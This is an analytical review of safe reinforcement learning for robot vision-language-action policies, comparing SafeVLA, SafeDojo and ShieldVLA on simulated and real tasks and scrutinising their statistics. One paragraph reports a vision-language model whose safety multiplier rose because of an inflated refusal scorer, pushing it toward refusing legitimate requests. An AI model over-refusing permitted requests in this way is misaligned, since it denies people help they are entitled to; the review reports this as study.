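In simulated houses, the SafeVLA policy had about a sixth as many recorded violations as FLaRe, which trains only for task success, and completed about as many tasks. On object search, it stayed within its safety limit in houses it had never seen, but exceeded the limit when the colours, lighting or materials changed. The policy was pretrained, but its trained network is hundreds of times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter VLA, so the experiments did not test the Lagrangian method on a large policy.

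### The three tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their policies in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. They built the Safety-CHORES benchmark from 150,000 generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects. In its object search task, the robot crosses several rooms to reach a named object. In the pick-up task, it starts in front of a surface and must grasp an object. The fetch task combines the two.

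| Task | Training steps | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Object search | 15 million | 200 |
| Pick-up | 15 million | 171 |
| Fetch | 25 million | 172 |

Training ran on eight H100 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues used about one house in eleven only for testing. The robot fails an episode if it doesn't finish the task within 600 steps.

The robot has two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one pointing at the arm. At each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning 6 or 30 degrees, moving the arm 2 or 10 cm, grasping, or ending the episode.

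### How the simulator counts violations

A short program checks for each of the five kinds of unsafe event and adds 1 to the cost when it finds one.

| Event | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision where few of the surrounding map points are reachable |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object that the robot saw recently but no longer has in view |
| Fragile collection | Contact with an object in a tight cluster that moves or breaks |
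| Critical point | A change to an object that a light test push would have moved |
| Dangerous equipment | Contact with an item on a list that includes gas canisters and handsaws |

Taken literally, these rules miss some collisions. If the robot drives into a sofa in plain view in the middle of an open room, neither the corner rule nor the blind-spot rule applies. The rules also don't account for force, so a light touch adds the same cost as a hard impact. But a robot that gets stuck can add to the cost at every step, so the cumulative cost partly measures how long robots stay stuck.

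A video on Zhang and colleagues' project page shows why they count these events separately from success. An unconstrained robot has to find and hold a bowl. It pushes a cooler across the floor, gets caught near a bathtub, scatters some billiard balls and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm. Then it completes the task, so the episode counts as a success.

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort accidents in the simulator logs into the five categories. This might reveal failures that fixed rules miss, but they report examples and no error rate.

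### A network of about 20 million parameters

The pretrained policy comes from *SPOC* (2023), which trained a network to imitate shortest paths through simulated houses. One transformer combines the camera images with the instruction, and another chooses an action based on the last 100 steps. This memory should help with blind spots, such as a chair that has left the robot's view. In SPOC's tests, replacing the action transformer with a simpler recurrent network lowered performance by 6.3 points.

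Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of parameters, but it can be estimated from their settings. Each of the two transformers has three layers of width 512. A standard layer of width d has about 4d² parameters for attention and usually 8d² for the rest, which comes to 3.1 million here, so the six layers have about 19 million. Their published training command selects a small DINOv2 image encoder, which adds about 22 million. Without the text encoder, the network therefore has about 41 million parameters, less than 1% as many as a 7-billion-parameter VLA.

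A policy this small avoids the main difficulties of training large ones. Training the two transformers along with two value functions of the same size would take about 0.9 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 336 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy and two value functions of its size. The network also outputs a probability for each of its 20 actions, so PPO needs no workaround for flow matching or action chunks.

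### Results against FLaRe and SPOC

FLaRe starts from the same pretrained policy, and Zhang and colleagues trained it for at least as many steps as SafeVLA. They also trained FLaRe-RS, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation (reward shaping). Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost per episode.

| Policy | Object search | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
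| Pretrained SPOC | 43.0%, 13.50 | 86.0%, 10.29 | 14.0%, 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

SafeVLA reduced cumulative cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues. This figure is based on the sum of the average costs for the three tasks, which fell from 62.80 to 10.31. Fetch makes up 69% of FLaRe's total, so it affects the result most. The reductions by task were 85% for object search, 95% for pick-up and 81% for fetch.

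Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's fetch cost as 8.984 instead of 8.084, which would make the overall reduction about 82%. It's unclear which is correct, because the reported 83.58% reduction follows from 8.084, but the reported average change in fetch cost under altered visuals follows from 8.984.

The abstract also reports a 3.85% increase in success. This is a relative increase of three percentage points, from an average of about 78% to about 81%. With this many test episodes, two equally good policies would typically differ by about 2.3 points by chance. The results are good evidence against a large loss of success, but they don't establish a gain.

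Hu and colleagues reported somewhat higher success for FLaRe on the original CHORES benchmark than Zhang and colleagues found in their tests. FLaRe scored 85.0% on object search, 91.8% on pick-up and 66.9% on fetch, for an average of 81.2%, almost the same as SafeVLA's 81.0%. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, since SPOC also did worse on object search in Zhang and colleagues' tests (43%) than in Hu and colleagues' (55%). Still, the comparison is another reason to doubt that the safety constraint improved task performance.

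The size of the safety gain depends on the baseline. Compared with the pretrained policy, SafeVLA reduced the safety cost by 86% on object search and 96% on pick-up, but by only 42% on fetch. FLaRe had tripled the pretrained policy's cost on fetch, so it is an easier baseline to beat on that task. However, the pretrained policy finished only 14% of its fetch episodes, which is far too few for a useful robot.

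Better recognition of the target didn't reliably make robots safer. Zhang and colleagues gave two other versions of SPOC the target's exact position in the image. For the smaller version, success on object search rose from 58.4% to 81.5%, but the safety cost also rose, from 14.6 to 23.5. For the larger version, success rose from 38.0% to 84.9%, and the safety cost stayed at about 17.5.

### Did the policy keep to its budget?

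During training on object search, the cost usually fell below the budget of 2.32 within about a million steps, or a fifteenth of the run. The multiplier was still changing after that, so the balance between reward and cost hadn't settled, and stopping at a different point could have produced a somewhat different policy.

In the test houses, the average cost was 1.85, 20% under budget. Zhang and colleagues report that no SafeVLA episode had a cumulative cost above 10. With costs between 0 and 10 and an average of 1.85, the standard error over 200 episodes can't be more than about 0.27. The average is 0.47 below the budget, so this policy probably meets the budget in houses like these.

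FLaRe's worst episode had a cost of 358. That episode would add 1.79 to an average over 200 episodes, almost as much as SafeVLA's average. Much of SafeVLA's advantage may therefore come from not getting stuck for hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the drop in worst-episode cost from 358 to 10 as a 35-fold reduction in severity, but the cost counts violations without measuring harm.

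They also say that the maximum of 10 covers all test episodes, which seems unlikely. SafeVLA's average on fetch was at least 8.08, so almost every fetch episode would have had to be near 10. The published correlations between cost and success correspond to about 190 episodes, which fits object search but neither of the other tasks. The claim about extreme episodes probably applies only to object search.

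Changing the budget gives the strongest evidence that the constraint controls the cost. Zhang and colleagues trained object-search policies with three budgets, each set to a percentage of FLaRe's cost at the end of training.

| Budget as share of FLaRe's cost | Budget | Measured cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 82% |
| 20% | 2.32 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 5.80 | 5.91 | 87% |

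The measured cost rose with the budget and exceeded it only once, by 2%, which could easily be chance. Success was about 4.5 points lower with the tightest budget than with the middle one, but with 200 episodes per policy, that gap could also be chance.

The uncertainty about the measured cost matters more for fetch, the hardest task. If the budget was 20% of FLaRe's test cost, or about 8.67, a cost of 8.084 would meet it but a cost of 8.984 would exceed it. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether SafeVLA satisfied its constraint on this task.

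Even a policy within budget may have few episodes without violations. If violations were independent, an average of 1.85 per episode would leave about 16% of episodes with none. The true share is probably higher because violations usually come in clusters, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. Nor do they report a safe success rate, the share of episodes that complete the task without a violation.

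### Unfamiliar colours and lighting

Zhang and colleagues tested the same policies in houses where they changed the colours of surfaces such as walls and floors, the lighting, and the materials of objects, first separately and then together. Each cell again shows success, then cost.

| Change | Object search | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.98 |
| Colour | 80.4%, 3.10 | 90.2%, 1.82 | 60.2%, 15.34 |
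| Lighting | 83.3%, 2.49 | 92.8%, 0.69 | 60.5%, 8.52 |
| Material | 83.9%, 2.98 | 91.6%, 0.64 | 65.3%, 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7%, 3.21 | 90.3%, 0.41 | 58.9%, 12.50 |

All four changes pushed the object-search cost over the budget of 2.32, by between 7% and 38%. The small excess under changed lighting could be chance, but that is less likely for the other three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits largely survive. That is fair in comparison with FLaRe, whose cost in unchanged houses was almost four times SafeVLA's worst result here, but not if the standard is staying within the budget. They don't test FLaRe with the same changes, so we can't tell which policy's behaviour is more sensitive to them.

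The pick-up results show how noisy these averages can be. Changing only the colours gave an average cost of 1.82 per episode, but changing colours, lighting and materials together gave 0.41. The extra changes probably didn't make the robot safer. The difference is about 240 violations over 171 episodes, and the robot could cause that many by getting stuck for half of one episode.

Of the three changes tested separately, altered colours gave the highest cost on every task, even though the policy had probably been trained with them. Hu and colleagues vary image colours when they train FLaRe, and the name of SafeVLA's training script indicates that SafeVLA does something similar.

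These changes affect only how the house looks. The robot's cameras and the physics stay the same, and nobody walks through the room. A cracked camera lens or a slippery floor could raise the cost by a different amount.

### Would a fixed penalty have worked as well?

Zhang and colleagues tried fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on object search. None of the resulting policies that met the budget matched SafeVLA's success rate. But each weight is ten times the one before, so the best value could easily lie between two of them. A stricter test would fix the weight at the learned multiplier's value near the end of training, then try a few values close to it.

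In theory, a fixed penalty can struggle when the best policy has to mix two very different behaviours. In a house with many situations, a robot can instead become a little more careful in each one, so a well-chosen fixed weight might come close to SafeVLA's result. The learned multiplier would still be more practical, because it found a suitable weight within one training run.

FLaRe-RS's poor results are weaker evidence against fixed penalties than they seem. Its cost on search was twice SafeVLA's budget, its cost on pick-up was slightly higher than plain FLaRe's, and its success on fetch fell to 45%. These results may come from the penalty Zhang and colleagues chose, which their list of training settings doesn't include. When Hu and colleagues added their own fixed collision penalty to FLaRe, collisions on fetch fell by 69% and success barely changed. They counted only collisions, so the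 costs in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Training without hazards

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept the training recipe but replaced the houses with single rooms that had no narrow corners, fragile collections or other planned hazards. The resulting policy had a cost of 5.01 on object search, compared with 1.85 for the full version. Its success rate was also lower, at 64.5% compared with 86.5%.

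We would expect a result like this from the Lagrangian method. If an easy room causes fewer violations than the budget allows, the multiplier falls to zero and the policy learns only from the task reward.

But the test both removed the hazards and limited training to one room, so the robot got no practice at driving through doorways or searching several rooms. That probably explains much of its lower success, and could explain some of the extra collisions. Training in full-size houses without the hazards would separate the two effects.

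Hazards also make Safety-CHORES more demanding than standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran four other policies on it and on three standard benchmarks, using the same rules for violations. Safety costs were 2.4 to 4.9 times as high on Safety-CHORES.

### Are failures as safe as successes?

Zhang and colleagues argue that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it completes the task, based on the correlation between an episode's success and its cost. For FLaRe the correlation was −0.39, so failed episodes tended to have more violations. For SafeVLA it was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.014, the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were really none. Because the p-value is above their threshold of 0.01, they accept that there is no correlation.

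That conclusion doesn't follow, because a p-value just above a threshold means that the evidence is slightly too weak for that threshold. This result would count as a correlation at the more common threshold of 0.05. With about 190 episodes, the plausible range for the true correlation is roughly −0.31 to −0.04, so failed episodes probably had somewhat higher costs.

The link seems weaker than in FLaRe, although the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of about 0.02, which would also miss the 0.01 threshold. Part of the change may come from the smaller range of costs. A policy whose costs run up to 358 has many more extreme failures to produce a strong correlation than one whose costs only reach 10. Failed episodes may also last longer, giving the robot more chances to collide.

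Zhang and colleagues also tested the policies on tasks that were nearly impossible, with new kinds of targets and unfamiliar instructions.

| Policy | Success | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 9% | 2.20 |
| Pretrained SPOC | 6% | 14.63 |
| FLaRe | 5% | 71.68 |

FLaRe, which trains for success alone, had a safety cost more than 32 times SafeVLA's and five times the pretrained policy's. This training seems to have made the robot persist in ways that cause repeated collisions.

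SafeVLA's safety cost was low partly because the robot often stood still, and a stationary robot rarely hits anything. According to Zhang and colleagues, it explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped moving when it found no way to complete the task. Stopping is reasonable when the task is impossible, and it is much better than repeatedly hitting a door frame for several minutes. But the low cost doesn't show that the robot moves safely in unfamiliar situations. Reporting violations per metre travelled would help show whether it does.

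The same explanation can't account for the main object-search result. SafeVLA reached its target in 86.5% of those episodes, so it must have moved through the houses.

### Other pretrained policies

The method also worked on four other navigation policies: EmbCLIP, Embodied-Codebook, and a version of each with the DINOv2 image encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained each policy with the safety constraint and tested it on Safety-CHORES and the three standard benchmarks. The safety cost fell by between 67% and 95% in all 16 combinations of policy and benchmark. Success rose in eight and fell in the other eight, with changes between −3.8 and +6.7 points.

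These results are the best evidence that the safety gain isn't limited to SPOC. But the experiments compare each policy only with itself before the extra training, not with a version trained further for success alone, so some of the improvement could come from more training in the simulator. FLaRe's results suggest that more simulator training alone doesn't remove most violations, at least for SPOC.

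### Repeated runs and real robots

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used, and their tables have no error bars, so each result seems to come from one training run. This matters little for the large drop in cost, which recurred with other budgets and other pretrained policies, but more for small differences, such as the three-point gain in success.

In the May 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues said they had not yet tested on physical robots because they lacked the facilities and equipment. They later added a demonstration on a real robot but gave no success or violation rates for it. The demonstration therefore shows that the policy can run on hardware, but doesn't show how often the robot hits something.

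Earlier work gives some reason to expect task skills to carry over from the simulator to real robots. Hu and colleagues reported that FLaRe succeeded in 80.7% of real-world attempts, and Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of 56% for SPOC. Safety may carry over less well. The simulator tracks exactly where every object is and when the robot touches it, but on a real robot, small errors in depth or braking distance could turn a near miss into a collision.

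The constraints also don't depend on the instruction, so a user can't change what counts as a violation by saying that a particular shelf is fragile. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation and say that real robots will still need external protection, such as physical barriers or a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

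## What do tests on OpenVLA-OFT and other large policies show?

Two 2026 studies applied SafeVLA's method to larger policies, including the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT. In both, the constrained policy was safer than one without a constraint and, on average, completed at least as many tasks. The safety gains were smaller than in SafeVLA's own experiments, and a newer method usually did better. But the developers of the newer methods ran these comparisons themselves, so the results are stronger evidence that a constraint helps a large VLA than that the newer methods are better than SafeVLA's.

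### Obstacles on the table

The first study used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA* because robot arms rarely hit anything in the original LIBERO tasks. They took 16 of those tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and added everyday objects as obstacles. At Level I the obstacle is near the object the robot must pick up, and at Level II it is in the path of the robot's movement. Each task has 50 test episodes per level. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can knock over a milk carton and still succeed. Safe success requires finishing the task without touching the obstacle.

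*SafeDojo* used this benchmark to compare several ways of training OpenVLA-OFT. All started from a version already trained to imitate collision-free SafeLIBERO demonstrations. That version avoided collisions in about 67% of episodes across the two levels and succeeded in 52%. When Hu, Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, it avoided collisions in only 6–20% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks, and succeeded in 26%. The two studies may detect collisions differently, but the safe demonstrations probably explain much of the gap. Reinforcement learning therefore had less to fix than in SafeVLA's experiments.

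### Practising inside a video model

SafeDojo (June 2026) trains the policy on episodes generated by a 14-billion-parameter video model. The video model first learns from 1,500 recorded simulator episodes for each group of four tasks, and half of these episodes include collisions. It then takes the latest camera image and the policy's next eight arm movements, and generates the eight images the camera would probably record. The policy uses the last of these images to choose its next eight movements. Each generated episode continues this way for up to 240 steps, or 512 on the longest tasks.

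Two smaller networks score each imagined episode. The first estimates from each generated image whether the task is complete. The reward is the average of these estimates, so completing the task earlier can give a higher reward. The second network, with about a million parameters, estimates the probability of contact at each step from the video model's internal state and the planned movements. The cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in the episode.

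The policy update uses constrained GRPO and normalizes reward and cost separately, as Girgis and colleagues recommend. It compares 16 imagined episodes from the same starting point. After each batch, the multiplier changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the budget of 0.2.

Because the cost is an average over the 16 riskiest steps, a robot that meets the budget can have a lower safe success rate than one that exceeds it, even if the contact predictions are perfect. A robot that touches the obstacle for three steps in every episode has a safe success rate of zero, but it meets the budget because its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. A robot that touches the obstacle for 16 steps in a quarter of its episodes, and never in the rest, exceeds the budget with a cost of 0.25, though its safe success rate could be as high as 75%.

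### Results with familiar obstacles

The table covers Level I, where each method had 800 test episodes. The last two columns are averages of *SafeDojo*'s results across the 16 tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains in a video model, but only for task success.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision | Steps in contact per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 18.2 |
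| PPO | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 19.4 |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 16.1 |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 15.4 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 10.6 |

Compared with plain PPO, SafeVLA's method raised safe success by about five percentage points without lowering overall success. The gain is modest but probably real, since two equally good policies would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance over this many episodes. Time in contact with obstacles fell by 17%, whereas cumulative cost in SafeVLA's own experiments was 84% lower than FLaRe's.

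SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA's method comes mainly from completing more tasks. The two had almost the same share of episodes without a collision. About 17% of each method's successes involved a collision, compared with 26% for PPO. But SafeDojo's robot spent a third fewer steps in contact, so its collisions tended to be shorter.

WMPO has no safety constraint but still finished more tasks than PPO, which suggests that practice in a video model accounts for part of SafeDojo's higher success rate. SafeDojo's success rate was about four points higher than WMPO's, and its safe success rate was about eight points higher. The constraint may not explain all of these gains, because the two methods may differ in other ways.

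### Longer tasks

The Long tasks require two placements in a row, such as putting both a soup can and a box of cream cheese in a basket. On these tasks, SafeVLA's method had a success rate of 38.0%, compared with 49.0% for PPO. Safe success was about the same, at 31.0% for SafeVLA's method and 31.5% for PPO.

Here the constraint raised the share of episodes without a collision from 69.5% to 80%, but the robot also failed the task more often. The policy may have become too cautious to finish in time, though a poorly chosen budget or multiplier could have the same effect.

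More time would probably not have helped SafeVLA's method, which seems to have had a longer time limit than its rivals. Its episodes averaged 584 steps on one Long task, so its limit must have been at least 584, although Hu, Liu and colleagues set the benchmark's limit at 550. In the same comparison, a method that never completed the task averaged exactly 500 steps, which suggests its episodes ended at 500. *SafeDojo* doesn't explain the difference.

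No reinforcement-learning method improved on the imitation-trained policy's 34% safe success on the Long tasks at Level I. SafeDojo also scored 34%. Small errors in a video model build up from one group of eight images to the next, and a 512-step episode has 64 such groups. This buildup can't be the only problem, because PPO and SafeVLA's method also failed to improve on imitation.

### Obstacles in new places

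All the policies trained only on Level I, so Level II tests whether they can avoid obstacles in positions they haven't practised with.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| PPO | 52.1% | 43.3% | 70.4% |
| SafeVLA's method | 56.5% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| WMPO | 55.8% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
| SafeDojo | 57.0% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

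SafeVLA's method did as well as SafeDojo here. Their safe success rates differed by one episode out of 800, and SafeVLA's method avoided collisions slightly more often. Its gain over PPO was a little larger than at Level I, so the policy had learned more than how to avoid particular obstacle positions.

SafeDojo's eight-point advantage at Level I disappeared when the obstacles moved, possibly because its video model and contact predictor had learned only from Level I recordings. A policy trained on them could become better at handling those layouts than at avoiding obstacles in general.

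### Fifty trials on a real arm

*SafeDojo* also reports trials on Franka robot arms, with a box in the robot's path. The five tasks included putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. Each method had ten trials per task.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Successes that touched the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36% | 14% | 11 of 18 |
| SafeVLA's method | 40% | 36% | 2 of 20 |
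| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% | 3 of 38 |

The last column is the clearest sign that safety training carried over to hardware. PPO hit the box in most of its successful trials, while the other two methods did so in few of theirs. WoVR, another method that trains in a video model without a safety cost, succeeded in 66% of trials but touched the box in 22 of its 33 successes.

With 50 trials per method, the gap between 36% and 70% is too large to be explained by chance in the trials alone. The cause is less clear. SafeDojo adapted to the real tasks using simulation data and 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, with no unsafe recordings from the real robot. The description doesn't include how PPO and SafeVLA's method were trained on the physical tasks, although both normally learn from an environment that can detect collisions. If their training was less suitable, that would explain some of SafeDojo's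 lead.

### The multiplier hardly has time to adapt

*SafeDojo* tested its multiplier on one Level I task, in which the robot picks up a bowl standing between a small dish and a plate. The runs with different starting values gave very different results:

| Starting multiplier | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Running only 20–100 policy updates limits how far the multiplier can move from its starting value. At the chosen checkpoint's predicted cost of 0.101, the multiplier falls by about 0.005 per update. A multiplier that starts at 0.6 would be around 0.5 after 20 updates and 0.1 after 100. Even at a predicted cost of zero, the multiplier would fall by only 0.01 per update.

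This also helps explain why switching off adaptation made little difference, since an adaptive multiplier is almost a fixed penalty in such a short run. With a starting value of 0.3, safe success was 48% with the adaptive multiplier and 46% with a fixed one. If each test had 50 episodes, as in the main results, the difference is one episode. Overall success was higher with the fixed multiplier, at 68% compared with 60%, but this could also be chance.

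Removing the contact predictor lowered safe success from 48% to 38%. A drop is expected, but two equally safe policies could easily differ by ten points over 50 episodes. The starting-value results have the same problem, and they seem to come from one training run each. The differences between 0.2 and its neighbours may therefore be partly due to chance, though the drop to 26% at 0.6 is less likely to be.

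SafeDojo used a starting value of 0.2 for its main results, which for this task are the same 74% and 58%. The developers therefore tuned the starting value on a task that also counts towards the final score. This barely affects the average, since SafeDojo still leads SafeVLA's method by 7.5 points in safe success at Level I when that task is left out.

### Predicted contacts and real contacts

The predicted cost of 0.101 was well below the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the deployed policy satisfies the original constraint. The cost comes from imagined episodes and a learned predictor, and it is averaged over the 16 riskiest steps instead of totaled over each episode.

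The same task gives some idea of the possible gap. In the simulator, the robot collided in 28% of test episodes and spent an average of 8.7 steps per episode in contact. If we apply the formula for the 16 riskiest steps to the actual contacts, the cost could be from about 0.06 to 0.28, depending on how the contacts were spread over the episodes, so the policy could be well within the budget or 40% above it.

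The contact predictor was good at ranking risks. Given one step with a contact and one without, it assigned the step with contact a higher probability 91–97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. But a budget also depends on the size of the probabilities. Halving every prediction would leave this ranking score unchanged but halve the amount counted against the budget, so the policy could have twice as much contact before the multiplier rose.

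Overestimates can also raise the multiplier when the real cost is already low. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes this in a vision-language model trained to refuse harmful requests without refusing legitimate ones. An automatic scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, and the multiplier on refusals climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the model wrongly refused only 2% of legitimate requests. The model still assisted with 7.6% of harmful requests, only slightly less than the 8.9% after standard GRPO. In SafeDojo, overstated contact probabilities would put too much weight on avoiding contact and could make the robot too cautious. Its developers could check for both kinds of error by regularly comparing predicted contacts with contacts in the simulator, then correct the predictions before using them to update the multiplier.

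### Was SafeVLA's method at its best?

*SafeDojo* gives no budget, starting multiplier or multiplier learning rate for its version of SafeVLA's method. This is a serious gap because SafeDojo's own safe success on one task ranged from 26% to 58% depending on the starting multiplier. That range is four times SafeDojo's average lead at Level I. If SafeVLA's method is similarly sensitive, better settings might have changed the ranking.

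The number of updates could matter even more. All the baselines had the same number of policy updates. If that number was also 20–100, SafeVLA's multiplier was updated at most a thirty-sixth as many times as in the original object-search experiment. Starting at the original value of 0.001, the multiplier might have been too low to have any effect for much of the run.

SafeDojo may also have benefited from how the tasks were divided. SafeDojo and WMPO trained a separate policy for each task, but *SafeDojo* refers to a single SafeVLA checkpoint for the Spatial group, which suggests that one SafeVLA policy had to learn all four tasks. The comparison also has no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much either method's result would vary with a different random seed.

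SafeVLA's method had the advantage of training in the actual test simulator, while SafeDojo had to rely on imagined images. But SafeVLA's method also led to more collisions during training. One SafeVLA run accumulated 4,282 unsafe episodes, compared with the 750 that SafeDojo used for each group of tasks. Having fewer unsafe episodes would matter more on a physical robot than in a simulator. SafeDojo needed 32 GPUs to train its policy.

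Results for another baseline, AEGIS, varied with who tested it and on which policy. Hu, Liu and colleagues developed AEGIS, a filter that estimates where the obstacle is and changes arm movements that would bring the robot's hand too close to it. In their tests on the VLA π0.5, AEGIS raised success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but in SafeDojo's tests on OpenVLA-OFT at Level I, it lowered success from 52.1% to 32.4%. The filter did prevent collisions in SafeDojo's tests, raising the share of episodes without one from 64% to 82%, but the robot often failed to finish the task afterwards. Hu, Liu and colleagues had warned that avoiding an obstacle can take the robot into positions that its training didn't cover. OpenVLA-OFT may recover from such positions less well than π0.5.

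### Replacing reward with safety near danger

In the second study, published in September 2026, Tayal and Nambi introduce ShieldVLA. A Lagrangian method combines reward and safety cost in every situation, whereas ShieldVLA trains only on reward where the robot seems able to stay safe and only on safety where it doesn't.

ShieldVLA makes this decision with its safety model, a reachability critic that estimates whether the robot can avoid all future violations after taking an action. The critic learns from a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the current situation is safe and negative when it isn't. Its value for an observation o and action a satisfies

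Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(o) + γ min(ℓ(o), best next Q)

where γ is the discount factor. The minimum carries future danger back to earlier steps. Suppose a robot is driving fast towards a wall. Its current margin is 0.5, but even the best next action has a value of −0.2. With γ at 0.99, the current action's value is 0.005 − 0.198, or about −0.19. The critic therefore marks the action as unsafe while the robot is still clear of the wall. An ordinary cost value function adds up expected violations instead, so a small chance of a long collision can look the same as a large chance of a short one.

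If the critic's value is above a small threshold, the policy gets an ordinary PPO update for task reward. If it is below, training ignores the reward and changes the action in the direction that raises the critic's value. A weight β sets the strength of this change:

β ← clip(β + η (measured cost − budget), 0.5, 15)

This is nearly the plain multiplier rule, with η as its learning rate. ShieldVLA therefore still has an adjustable safety weight that accumulates past violations, and windup can still occur, up to the limit of 15. But a high β doesn't reduce the weight on reward in situations that the critic rates as safe. Because of the lower limit, training also keeps correcting actions that the critic rates as unsafe, even when the policy is under budget.

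### SafeVLA's method against ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT, the navigation VLA OmniVLA, and the small SPOC policy that SafeVLA used. They also tested it on a simple simulated car. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost per episode.

| Policy and task | No safety training | SafeVLA's method | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, reaching | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |
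| OmniVLA, navigation | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| SPOC, object search | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| SPOC, fetch | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |

SafeVLA's method reduced the cost by 70% on OpenVLA-OFT and by 34% on OmniVLA, and increased success on both. The results are encouraging for large policies, but the tasks are simple. In the OpenVLA-OFT task, a simulated arm has to reach a target without touching a single upright cylinder. In the OmniVLA task, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball in a walled arena. The cost in this task is the number of steps the robot spends inside a zone around one obstacle, which involves no physical impact.

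ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA's method on all four tasks. Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three random seeds per task, and the results varied little, but they give only one result for SafeVLA's method. On object search, ShieldVLA's cost was 0.38 lower, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between seeds. If SafeVLA's method varies as much, that difference could be chance. The gaps on the two large policies are much wider.

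The baseline's settings are again unclear for the large policies. Tayal and Nambi say they used SafeVLA's exact policy-update recipe on the SPOC tasks, and its costs there closely match the original ones. For OpenVLA-OFT and OmniVLA, they list budgets of 2.0 and 3.0 for ShieldVLA but none for SafeVLA's method. If SafeVLA's method had the same budgets, its final costs were about five to seven times those limits. The multiplier would then still have been rising, which would suggest an unfinished or badly tuned run.

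ShieldVLA also exceeded these budgets, with costs of 3.50 and 6.90. Its lower costs are an improvement, but they don't show that it can keep a large policy within a chosen limit. It did meet its budgets on the two SPOC tasks.

### The gate and the critic

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA's method in both the critic and how training uses it. To isolate the second difference, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but added its safety penalty to the reward, with an adjustable multiplier. On the OmniVLA task, this version had a success rate of 33% and a safety cost of 7.80, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the full version, which uses a gate between reward and safety.

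The ShieldVLA paper concludes that the gate explains the method's advantage. The success results fit this conclusion, since the penalty version did no better than SafeVLA's method. But most of the reduction in cost did not require the gate. The new critic and its training signal account for 6.8 points of the 7.7-point reduction from SafeVLA's cost of 14.6.

The gain in success is also larger than expected from this change. Like the gate, the penalty has no effect in most safe situations, because it is zero whenever the critic's value is positive. Apart from a small difference in the threshold, the gate differs mainly by removing the task reward in dangerous situations. That could help if the reward keeps driving the robot towards a goal behind the obstacle, but the 21-point gain comes from one task and needs to be confirmed on others.

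The reliability of the training signal is also uncertain. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model rates each camera image for hazards such as nearby obstacles, and a simple formula converts the ratings into the safety margin. On object search, the ratings barely separated images from safe and unsafe episodes, with a ranking score of 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

Tayal and Nambi also tried a simpler signal that records only whether the robot has collided. This lowered the cost to 1.20 on OpenVLA-OFT and 2.80 on OmniVLA, which met both budgets, but success fell to 25% and 31%. The image ratings therefore gave both large policies higher success than the collision signal did, but with more violations. On the fetch task, the collision signal gave higher success than the ratings (60% compared with 49%), but also a higher cost.

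### What counts as success?

Tayal and Nambi define success in their main text as reaching the goal with no violations (safe success), but in their appendix they define it for the simulated car as reaching the goal, with or without violations.

The stricter definition fits the results for SafeVLA's method on SPOC. Zhang and colleagues reported 86.5% ordinary success on object search at a cost of 1.85, while Tayal and Nambi report 59% at a cost of 1.82. If the 59% is safe success, it adds a measure that the original results didn't include.

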